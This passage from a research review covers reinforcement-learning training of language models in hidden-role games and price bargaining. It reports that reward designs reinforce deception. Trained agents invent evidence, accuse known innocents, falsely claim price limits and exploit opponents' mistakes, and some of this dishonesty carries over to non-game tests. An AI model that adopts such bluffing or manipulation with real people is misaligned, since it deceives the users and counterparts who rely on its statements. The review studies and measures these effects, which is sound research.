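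Training with win-loss rewards nevertheless worked for He and colleagues in three hidden-role games. Their Qwen3-4B model won 33% of games before training, 57% after imitating the winning turns of stronger models, and 81% after reinforcement learning. In Werewolf, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation, and they won 36 of those 37. The imitation stage and the large batches of 288 games per update may explain why training worked better here than for Zhang, Zhai and colleagues.

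*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit differently. One model plays every seat, and each player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The paper uses PPO instead of GRPO because the players in a game affect one another, so it doesn't treat them as independent samples for GRPO to compare. PPO has a second network that estimates after each turn how well the player is likely to do. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each turn from the changes in this estimate and the final result, so a good turn can earn credit even in a lost game. It then spreads that advantage over the tokens in the turn.

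Players eliminated early receive only 75% of their reward, which creates a small conflict within the team. Suppose a werewolf can draw suspicion onto itself, so that it dies early but its team wins 80% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If it protects itself and the team wins only 65% of the time, its expected reward is at most 0.65, so it can earn more by protecting itself even though its team wins less often.

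In self-play, one side wins even if both write nonsense. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 check whether each message was natural, reasoned and properly formatted, and removed the turn's reward if the message failed. Training broke down easily without this filter, early stopping and an initial stage of imitation.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for the discussion itself. In their version of Among Us, four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss who did it and vote. Between messages, each living crewmate must state whom it would vote for. The training uses these answers in two ways.

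For listening, each crewmate learns to predict the true impostor q from everything it has seen and heard, τ:

L = −log π(q | τ)

A crewmate that assigns a probability of 0.25 to the actual impostor has a loss of 1.39, which falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. This is ordinary supervised learning, since the game program records who the impostor is.

For speaking, the reward is the change in B, the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true impostor:

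r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

If three crewmates' beliefs rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.5. The impostor's reward has the opposite sign, so the impostor gains by making the crewmates less certain. Without discounting, the changes over a whole discussion add up to the final B minus the initial B, so each message gets credit only for what it adds. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations with one listener.

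With both additions, the crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The trained crewmates accused suspects and cited evidence, which they often invented. The speaking reward depends on whether others come to suspect the right player, so a lie that points to the impostor is rewarded as much as the truth, and crewmates can learn to lie even though they are looking for the truth.

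Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, reward a message for its likely effect on the next player. A language model first writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear and three that it wouldn't. A small trained model then rewrites the speaker's message, and a frozen model calculates how probable each reply has become:

R = Σ log P(desired reply) − Σ log P(undesired reply)

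If a rewrite doubles the probability of each desired reply and halves that of each undesired one, the reward R rises by 6 · log 2, or about 4.2, whether or not the message is true. In Werewolf games among a mixed pool of agents, adding these rewrites to the strongest earlier agent raised its win rate from 72.8% to 84.2% as a werewolf and from 24.9% to 29.1% as a villager.

### Labelled moves and scores for social skills

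In *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues label individual moves as good or bad. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only such a label for each response, not a pair of responses to compare. The labels come from three sources:

- Rules of thumb cover night actions and votes. For example, it is good for a werewolf to attack a player with a special role.
- Votes cover speeches. A speech counts as bad if the other players then vote the speaker out.
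- GPT-4o checks whether speeches agree with the facts of the game.

Labelling each move separately worked better than labelling every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. The average win rate was 54.5% with separate labels and 45.8% with win-loss labels. But the separate labels reflect their designers' ideas of good play. If the werewolves frame an honest villager, the villager's truthful speech can count as bad.

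For full games, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues replaced the win-loss reward with scores for social reading and social influence:

R = λ₁ · reading + λ₂ · influence + λ₃ · useful events − penalties

The weights λ set how much each part counts. The reading score measures how well a player identifies the hidden roles. The influence score measures whether later votes move the way the player intended, which for the good side means towards a werewolf. Useful events include voting out an enemy, and the penalties cover invalid output and illegal disclosures of hidden information. The researchers recorded wins but did not reward them, so the win rate tests whether the rewarded skills help in the game.

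The formula for scoring how well a model identifies evil players affects whether the model can do well by accusing everyone. If two of the four other players are evil, a model that accuses all four finds both, but half its accusations are wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the share of evil players found with the share of accusations that are correct, is only 0.67. *AVCORP* (2026) includes a weaker reward that gives 60% of the points for rating every player in a valid format and 40% for rating the evil players as strongly suspicious, so a model can earn full marks by rating everyone as extremely suspicious.

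The influence score has a weakness too. The trained model plays the whole good side, so many of the players who follow its advice are copies of itself. They may learn to recognise one another's style, which would defeat the purpose of hidden roles. Sarkar and colleagues saw a crude version of this when they trained all the crewmates together. The crewmates stopped speaking, then voted out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. They won nearly every game, but an impostor that knew the trick could stay silent. Keeping one crewmate frozen during training prevented the crewmates from adopting this strategy.

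He and colleagues compared training one seat with training a whole team. Both methods won about 80% of the games used in training, but in three unfamiliar games single-seat training won 54% and whole-team training 47%. This gap may be luck, since ten smaller single-seat runs ended between 41% and 51% on the unfamiliar games, and a repeat of the main run fell to 38%. A self-play version that calculated advantages separately for each team collapsed after about 90 updates.

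### What the win rates measure

The table lists the main results and the opponents. "Before" means after any imitation stage, except for Jiang and colleagues, who don't clearly state the comparison.

| Study | Trained side | Training opponents | Test opponents | Win rate before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Both, three games | Fixed Gemma-3-27B | The same model | 57 → 81 |
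| Jiang and colleagues | Werewolves | Copies of itself | Apparently the base model | 55 → 72 |
| Ye and colleagues | Both, nine-player Werewolf | A varied pool | Named models, some from the pool | 55 → 61 |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Good side, six-player Werewolf | Fixed models | Training games | 25 → nearly 100 |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Good side, nine-player Werewolf | Fixed models | Training games | 10 → 95–100 |
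| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | One side, Avalon | Fixed models | Training games | Near 0 → 65–75 |

The largest increases come from games against opponents that couldn't adapt. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested their nine-player team against nine other models. It won between 72% and 96% of the games, so it had not merely learned the habits of one opponent. But none of these models had trained to beat it, and copies of the trained model still played every good-side seat, so the test couldn't show whether the copies shared a private code.

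Sarkar and colleagues come closest to measuring exploitability. After each round of self-play, they trained new impostors against the current crewmates and new crewmates against the current impostors. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% after a few rounds. The new opponents gained little, which suggests that the strategies were fairly robust. A better training method might still find a weakness, so the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

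Testing a model against a new opponent that doesn't learn can also be informative. The next table shows how often He and colleagues' model won across all six games, including the three it hadn't trained on.

| Side | Opponent | After imitation, % | After reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 40.8 | 57.2 |
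| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The majority side's improvement carried over in full, but the hidden side's disappeared. The model had apparently learned how to deceive Gemma in particular.

Training against a pool of opponents should reduce this problem. Ye and colleagues found that it gave an average win rate of 53.4%, compared with 48.3% for self-play. The self-play model won more often than the pool-trained model against the model it had trained with (62% vs. 52%) and less often against GPT-4o (44% vs. 63%). The two tied when they played each other. A larger model trained with the pool won 12 of 20 games against experienced people, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

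### Whether deception carries over to other tasks

These games allow deception, so a win-loss reward reinforces it whenever it works. In He and colleagues' experiment, training mainly changed the kind of deception players used. After 180 updates, hidden players stated known falsehoods in 8% of their speeches, down from 13% after imitation, but accused players they knew to be innocent in 34%, up from 22%. Other players can check a false statement about the game against the record, but they often can't disprove a suspicion.

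He and colleagues also ran the one direct test outside games, using AI-LieDar, which puts a model in conversations where it has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of conversations in each category.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
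|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

A partial lie conceals or dodges the problem. Reinforcement learning reduced outright lies, but partial lies replaced them, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. The model seems to have carried over from training a preference for deception that is hard to disprove, without becoming more deceptive overall. The experiment had no control model trained on games without deception, so other effects of training could explain the change. It also tested only one small model this way.

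Other evidence suggests that deception inside and outside games may be related. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with honesty. Strengthening it raised scores on an honesty test and reduced deception by impostors in Among Us. This suggests that the two kinds of deception share some internal mechanisms, but it doesn't show that practising one increases the other. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that training data with as little as 1% misaligned examples made models dishonest elsewhere. Those examples didn't come from games, where the rules permit deception, so the result may not apply to hidden-role games.

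Most projects that train models to play these games don't test whether the learned behavior poses risks outside the game. Ye and colleagues state that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from deception in the real world, but offer no experiment to support this. Sarkar and colleagues consider their crewmates' invented evidence potentially dangerous outside the game, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues warn that people could use a model's trained ability to influence others for manipulation, but neither group tested these concerns.

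*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives its lowest risk rating to two projects on deception in games, partly because each game resets when it ends. One of them is a poker-like system that can deceive only through its bids. The argument about resets is weaker for a language model, because training on the game changes the same weights the model uses to answer people outside it.

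## Training one bargainer against a fixed counterpart

Bargaining over a price is a mixed-motive game whose result is usually a number a program can read. The simplest way to train a negotiator is to keep its counterpart fixed.

### Two early systems

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to negotiate in English. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. One of them then trained by reinforcement learning on its own score, with a frozen imitation model as its partner. The researchers froze the partner because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. They still added a round of imitation after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

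Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen partner but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because fewer negotiations with people ended in agreement (67% instead of 77%). The two sides' combined score rose from 10.9 to 11.3 with the frozen partner but fell from 10.5 to 9.3 with people. Lewis and colleagues also saw agents feign interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

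Large language models start with much better English. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 play a version of the same game against itself and repeatedly fine-tuned it on the conversations that scored above average. Its score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, mostly because it learned to reach valid agreements. The researchers saw no sign of higher-level negotiating tactics. When they rewarded each player for its own score minus the other's, the model did not improve outside self-play. Players have little reason to agree under that reward, since any deal that gives one a positive reward gives the other a negative one.

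Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game whose seven players negotiate in private before they move. Cicero avoided the language problem by keeping strategy and text separate. A planning module chose moves for Cicero and its partners, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero reached human-level play. More recent projects again train a single model to choose the price and write the message.

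### Turning a price into a reward

A buyer's reservation price is the most it will pay, and a seller's is the least it will accept. If the buyer's is higher, the difference is the surplus, the total gain available from a deal. The agreed price determines how the buyer and seller split the surplus.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, to act as a buyer and keep as much of the surplus as possible. A frozen copy of the same model played the seller. They bargained over 802 products from Amazon, with up to six messages each. Every message contained private reasoning, text for the other side, and a formal action such as an offer or an acceptance. The formal action lets a program determine the price without interpreting the conversation.

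If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

with a minimum of −1. If there is no deal, the reward is 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1.

One of the products is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. A deal at $30 earns the buyer (56 − 30)/32.76, or 0.79. The seller gets the remaining 0.21. If the talks fail, the buyer earns 0 and the whole $32.76 is lost.

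These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking for the buyer. A price of $25 earns the buyer 0.95, so holding out for it is better than a certain deal at $30 only if the seller agrees more than 84% of the time. Paying the full $56 earns 0, the same as walking away.

For some products, the buyer's budget B is below the seller's cost C. Any price the seller is allowed to accept then exceeds the budget by at least C − B, so every deal earns the buyer −1 and the buyer should leave.

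A frozen language model playing the seller sometimes agrees to sell below cost, and a buyer trained on price alone would learn to provoke that mistake. The training program therefore checks each of the seller's replies and intercepts any that break the cost limit or the format. This prevents one kind of reward hacking, but the seller can still bargain badly within the rules.

### From deadlock to low prices

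Before training, the buyer offered $50 for the cologne. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer announced that its maximum was $56 and paid that. GRPO then compared eight negotiations over each product, with 64 products in every iteration. Liu, Chen and colleagues divide the run into four phases:

1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, and its share of the surplus rose.
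2. In iterations 12 to 20, its offers were so low that the seller often walked away. Conversations grew longer and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The reward stopped rising because the failed talks cancelled out the gains from a few very good deals.
3. In iterations 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and more talks ended in a deal.
4. In iterations 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of talks still succeeded.

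The paper credits the last phase to persuasion, but its published example is less clear. The trained buyer opened at $10 for the same cologne, and the seller immediately replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, then offered $30 with the words "I can go no higher", which was false, and the seller accepted. The buyer may have learned to persuade, or it may have learned that this seller states a low minimum after one very low offer. A run in which the buyer could send only prices would show how much its words add.

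The table compares buyers on 128 new products, with the same model playing the seller each time. The larger models had no special training for the task.

| Buyer | Talks ending in a deal, % | Buyer's share of surplus in those deals, % | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92.0 | 83.9 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73.4 | 23.9 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8 | 43.8 | 0.40 |
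| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.2 | 37.0 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 91.8 | 32.7 | 0.32 |

The trained buyer reached more deals than its untrained version, which can benefit both sides. It reached about as many deals as GPT-5.4, so nearly all of its advantage over GPT-5.4 came out of the seller's share.

### How the buyer fares with other sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, and against three hostile sellers. The hostile sellers used the same model as the training seller, with an added instruction to beg, insult or refuse to budge, so they differed from it mainly in manner.

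The paper reports results only for the buyer, but the seller's average share can be calculated as the deal rate minus the buyer's average share. This works because the two shares add up to 1 in every deal and both count as 0 when talks fail.

| Seller facing the trained buyer | Buyer's share, % | Seller's share, % | Lost in failed talks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training model, ordinary prompt | 77 | 15 | 8 |
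| Training model, begging | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Training model, insulting | 50 | 23 | 27 |
| Training model, unyielding | 13 | 27 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 41 | 34 | 25 |

The trained buyer's skill does carry over to GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer in the same position, it kept only 18% of the surplus, but it closed 91% of its talks, which left 73% of the surplus for the seller. Replacing it with the trained buyer raises the buyer's share by 23 points and lowers the seller's by 39, so 16 points of the surplus are lost. A higher reward for the buyer can therefore mean a worse result for the pair.

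The opposite happened with the unyielding seller. The trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of those talks, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, so both sides did better with the trained buyer.

The table also shows that the buyer and its training partner were not at a Nash equilibrium. The ordinary seller gets 15% of the surplus, while a seller given a short instruction to be stubborn gets 27%. A seller that was also learning would have a reason to become stubborn, even though the total gain would fall from 92% to 40%, and the buyer would then face a different seller from the one it had trained against.

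With the seller frozen, training the buyer is an ordinary single-agent problem, and the most it can produce is a best reply to that seller. In an equilibrium, the seller's policy must also be a best reply to the buyer's, and this method does not test whether it is.

Reaching an equilibrium would not determine a fair price, either. Suppose the buyer refuses to pay more than $30 for the cologne and the seller refuses to take less. Neither can gain by changing its limit alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both insist on $50, or on any other price between $23.24 and $56.

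### A seller facing several trained buyers

In July 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues froze the trained buyer and taught a seller to bargain with three copies of it at once (*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). Each buyer had a different hidden budget and could not see the other conversations. The seller had seven messages in total and could send at most three to any one buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them among the buyers. Every buyer opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget, so that the opening offer would not reveal the budget.

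The seller's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price L:

R = (P − C) / (L − C)

with a maximum of 1. It earned 0 without a deal and −1 if it offered to sell below cost or broke another rule. The training algorithm, CISPO, differs from GRPO mainly in how it limits large updates.

Training again passed through distinct stages. In the first 12 steps, the seller learned not to offer prices below its cost, a mistake that had ended about a quarter of its negotiations. From step 12 to 30, it closed more deals, but at prices close to cost. After step 30, it learned to find the buyer with the most money and hold out for a high price. By step 60, about 97% of its deals were with that buyer, up from 56% at step 30.

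In one example, a stroller organizer had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The untrained seller talked to one of the three buyers and sold for $19, which earned a reward of 0.015. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the full list price. One of them raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50. The seller accepted and earned a reward of 0.85. This buyer's budget was $38.37, so it kept 30% of the surplus, compared with an average of 84% for the same buyer policy in the April tests.

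On new products, the seller closed 83% of its negotiations and captured 70% of the gap between cost and list price in those deals. GPT-5.1 closed 68% and captured 18%. The two studies can't be compared directly because the July buyers compete with one another and have to start with a fixed offer. Still, a policy that did very well against one seller did poorly against a seller trained to face it.

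Here, the seller's interest partly matches the common interest, because finding the buyer who values the product most increases the total gain as well as the seller's share. In the example, the second-highest budget was $25.83, so selling to that buyer would have created a surplus of at most $7.08, compared with $19.62 for the actual sale.

A second test used five buyers, unrestricted opening offers and a wider mix of budgets. The trained seller earned an average reward of 0.54, against 0.40 for GPT-5.1, but closed 71% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. The reward gap was smaller than in the first test partly because the opening offers now hinted at the buyers' budgets, with the highest offer coming from the richest buyer 64% of the time. All the buyers were versions of the policy from a single training run, so this was only a modest test of how the seller performs with unfamiliar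 people or models.

Both studies kept one side fixed during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave open whether buyers and sellers that learn together would settle at an equilibrium or keep cycling through new ways to exploit each other.

### When the reward favors closing the deal

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a tougher negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1. The researchers fixed the opponent to keep rewards stable and to stop two learners from drifting into degenerate play together.

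Imitation made the models more selective. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. The larger model became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning reversed both the rise in surplus share and the fall in deal rate. As a seller, the larger model reached a deal in 99% of its negotiations, but its share of the surplus returned to 40%, almost exactly where it had started.

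Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which has four parts:

R = 0.5 · valid format + 0.5 · working tool calls + 0.5 · consistent offers + share of surplus

The last part of the reward is 0 whether the model walks away or accepts a deal that loses money. Suppose a seller whose cost is $100 receives a final offer of $95. Refusing and accepting earn the same reward, so nothing discourages the bad deal. Accepting does earn a reward whenever a good deal is possible, and the model can carry that habit into negotiations where none is. In negotiations with o3-mini where no deal could benefit both sides, the smaller model made a losing sale 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

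The April buyer received a penalty of −1 for exceeding its budget, and its rate of over-budget offers fell from 10.4% to 0.1%. This supports the diagnosis, although the two projects also differ in their models, opponents and tools.

But the missing penalty explains only part of the result. For the larger model as a seller, closing more deals was the right response to the reward, because holding out had lost it too many deals. After imitation, it closed 49% of possible deals and kept at most 68% of the surplus in them, or no more than 34% per negotiation on average. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99% and kept 40% of the surplus in them, or about 40% per negotiation.

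The smaller model's results as a buyer don't fit this explanation. After imitation, it earned about 28% of the surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20% in each deal, so it would have earned less even if every negotiation had succeeded. Training therefore reduced the surplus it earned, which the last part of the reward measures. The other three parts can add up to 1.5, more than the maximum of 1 for the surplus, and may have outweighed it. This pilot, with 200 training steps, may also have failed to optimize the reward well.

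A bargainer can win a high share of the surplus and still close most of its deals. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of five frontier models without further training. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost and then made large concessions. It had both the highest share of the surplus, 77%, and the highest deal rate, 96%. Its share ranged from 88% when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68% when the buyer was also o3, so a result against one counterpart is weak evidence of how a bargainer will do against another.

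All these rewards count only money, but buyers also care about what they get. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 20 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one in each pair. Profit alone predicted their choices with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that also counted how far the buyer had lowered the asking price, and how close the purchase was to the product it wanted, scored 0.80. The broader measure had an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to these same choices. Still, a reward based only on price treats failing to buy the product as no worse than paying the full budget for it, while many buyers would rather have the product.

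## Training for profit and the honesty of both bargainers

If a buyer with a $56 budget says it can't pay more than $30, it is bluffing, and a reward based only on price reinforces the bluff whenever it works. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how honest buyers and sellers were, and how readily they believed each other, before and after training for profit.

The bargaining game lasts up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller each submit a price and a free-text message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Without a deal, both earn 0. A program draws the seller's reservation price from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a deal can always benefit both.

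The game has four versions: both agents know both reservation prices, only the seller knows both, only the buyer knows both, or each agent knows only its own. An agent that doesn't know the other's price still knows the range it was drawn from.

### The Nash bargaining solution

To judge how evenly the agents divide the gain, the study uses the Nash bargaining solution. This is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If a bag of rice is worth $1.00 to the seller and $2.00 to the buyer, the product at price p is

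(p − 1)(2 − p)

The product of the two sides' gains has a slope of 3 − 2p, which is zero at p = $1.50. Each side then gains $0.50, and the product is 0.25. At $1.80, the gains are $0.80 and $0.20, and the product is 0.16.

John Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The agreement should leave no possible gain unused, treat players in identical positions alike, not depend on the units used to measure each side's gain, and not change when someone removes options that the players would not have chosen.

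The Nash bargaining solution differs from a Nash equilibrium. As in the cologne example, any price between the buyer's and seller's limits can be an equilibrium, even one that heavily favors one side.

### Ignorance paid off for untrained models

Theory predicts that the better-informed side can take most of the surplus. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $2.00 can insist on $1.99. The opposite happened when five untrained models each played against itself. The surplus shares below count failed talks as 0, but at least 97.5% of talks succeeded in every condition. Honesty is scored from 0 to 4.

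| Model | Uninformed buyer's share, % | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed seller's share, % | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 1.09 | 68 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 1.04 | 64 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 1.20 | 62 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 1.13 | 67 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 1.25 | 64 | 1.23 |

The opening offers explain much of this. In the test games, the seller's limit for rice lay between $1.20 and $2.10. An uninformed agent typically opened about a fifth of the way into the other's range, which for a rice buyer means about $1.38. A seller whose real limit was $1.80 couldn't accept that, but the offer still lowered the prices in later bargaining. About two thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers went beyond the other side's real limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The uninformed agents then conceded more,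 but not enough to lose the advantage their opening offers had given them.

The informed agents also failed to use what they knew. They opened slightly less aggressively than they did under full information and made larger concessions. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and likewise found that models open at the extremes of the possible range regardless of their bargaining position, while people adapt.

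When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's games, the uninformed buyer kept about half its price advantage and the uninformed seller kept most of its smaller advantage. The result may depend on how the study built its price ranges, and it did not appear in Qwen3-8B, the smaller model they later trained.

### Scoring honesty and credulity

GPT-5.2 was given both reservation prices and scored the conversations. The honesty score concerns what an agent says about its own reservation price, and the credulity score concerns how it treats the other side's claims.

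| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but with distrust |
| 2 | Keeps harmful information to itself | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is open about its limit but still bargains | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps the other side against its own interest | Trusts against its own interest |

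In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and could accept as little as $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. It scored 0. GPT-5.2, selling bananas, truthfully said its minimum was $1.20 and still got $1.55 from a buyer who would have paid $2.00. It scored 3.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.2, by having Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2 score 640 of the same games. Fable and GLM agreed with each other much more closely than either did with GPT-5.2, which rarely classed anything as an outright lie. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 to 3% of sellers, while Fable gave that score to 25%.

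One researcher also scored 20 games without seeing the models' scores. The researcher's ratings exactly matched GPT-5.2's in 27% of cases and Fable's in 56%. Three quarters of those games were chosen because the judges disagreed on them, so these figures understate agreement on typical games.

GLM rescored every game in the study. The two judges' rankings of the 16 experiments by average honesty had a correlation of 0.98. The honesty scores are therefore useful for comparing groups of games, but not for deciding whether a particular agent lied. Credulity scores are less reliable because the judges agreed less about them.

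### Training one side

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, using GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal, with no term for honesty. When they trained one role, an untrained copy of the model played the other.

The table compares each trained agent with the untrained model in games where only the trained side knew both limits. One point is 1% of the surplus.

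| Trained role | Algorithm | Price, points | Trained side's profit, points | Trained side's honesty | Other side's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −45 | +34 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −46 | +37 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| Seller | GRPO | +35 | +31 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
| Seller | CISPO | +47 | +18 | −0.72 | +0.02 |

The buyer and the seller both learned to get better prices and became less honest. The untrained buyer trusted the GRPO seller much more, but the other changes in how much the other side trusted them were too small to distinguish from chance.

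When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more trusting (by 0.11 or 0.12), while trained sellers became much less trusting (by 0.40 or 0.65).

Buyer training seems to have prevented few deals. CISPO buyers had a deal rate 6 percentage points higher than GRPO buyers, and in a separate comparison the total gain was unchanged or slightly higher. Seller training lowered the deal rate by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The seller's profit figures are approximate, because the changes in the two sides' profits should add up to the change in the deal rate, but they add up to −20 and −48 points instead of −13 and −28.

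The CISPO seller's average price was above the most the buyer should have paid. For the rice buyer with a $2.00 limit, that would be a price of about $2.03. In the buyer training by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a program blocked counterparts from accepting a loss. The CISPO seller's training had no such safeguard, so the seller partly learned to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes.

Untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 2 for honesty, so even a fall of 0.72 leaves it near 1.3. The larger models in the earlier table scored between 1.0 and 1.3 without any bargaining training. This comparison is rough because the games and settings differ, but it suggests that training for profit lowered a fairly honest small model's score closer to those of stronger models.

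### Training both sides together

In joint training, one set of added weights learned both roles by self-play, and the result favored the seller. With CISPO and an uninformed seller, the price rose by 21 points. The seller's average profit rose by 15 points and the buyer's fell by 22, so their combined gain fell from 90% to 83% of what was available. When only one side was informed, the jointly trained model's deal rate was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than the untrained model's when it played the seller or both sides.

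When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's honesty hardly changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO. The buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15 with both methods, even as the seller became less honest.

Training was unlikely to lead to an even split, because each role is rewarded for its own profit and that reward doesn't favor the midpoint. The untrained model's prices already favored the seller, at 6 to 19 points above the midpoint, and training changed the seller's play two to three times as much as the buyer's.

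The same reward leads to lost deals because it doesn't count the buyer's loss. Suppose the rice seller asks for $1.50 and 95% of talks succeed, so each side earns an average of $0.475. If the seller asks for $1.80 instead and 80% of talks succeed, the seller's average rises to $0.64, while the buyer's falls to $0.16 and the total falls from $0.95 to $0.80.

Agents could avoid these lost deals even when neither side knows the other's limit. The two ranges meet at a single price, $2.10 for the rice in the test. A trade at that price never leaves either side worse off, so two agents could agree on it every time without exchanging messages.

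The paper calls the outcome of joint training an equilibrium, but it didn't test whether either side could do better by changing its policy. In one published example, a buyer with a limit of $6.17 for a bag of salt bid $5.50, the seller asked for $7.00, and they traded at $6.50 in the next round. The buyer would have done better by refusing, so its play was not a best response, at least in this game.

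### Tests without messages, at other prices and with other rewards

If trained agents profit by misleading each other, removing the messages should weaken them. Removing them raised the price the CISPO buyer paid an uninformed seller from 22 points below the midpoint to 1 point below. But an untrained buyer without messages paid about 22 points above the midpoint, so training still saved the buyer about 23 points, down from 40 with messages. The GRPO buyer's price against an uninformed seller didn't change when the messages were removed. The paper's conclusion that buyer training exploits the text is therefore only partly right.

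Without messages, the CISPO seller still asked for high prices but lost most of its sales. Its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when it was uninformed, and from 76% to 30% when it was informed. Its messages apparently helped persuade buyers to accept prices they would otherwise have refused.

The honesty score may also partly measure how tough the offers are, because the judge sees the prices as well as the messages. In the salt example, the seller's opening message was bland and made no claim about the seller's limit, much like the untrained model's, yet the judge scored the seller's honesty 0. Hiding the prices from the judge would show how much of the fall in the honesty score comes from what agents say.

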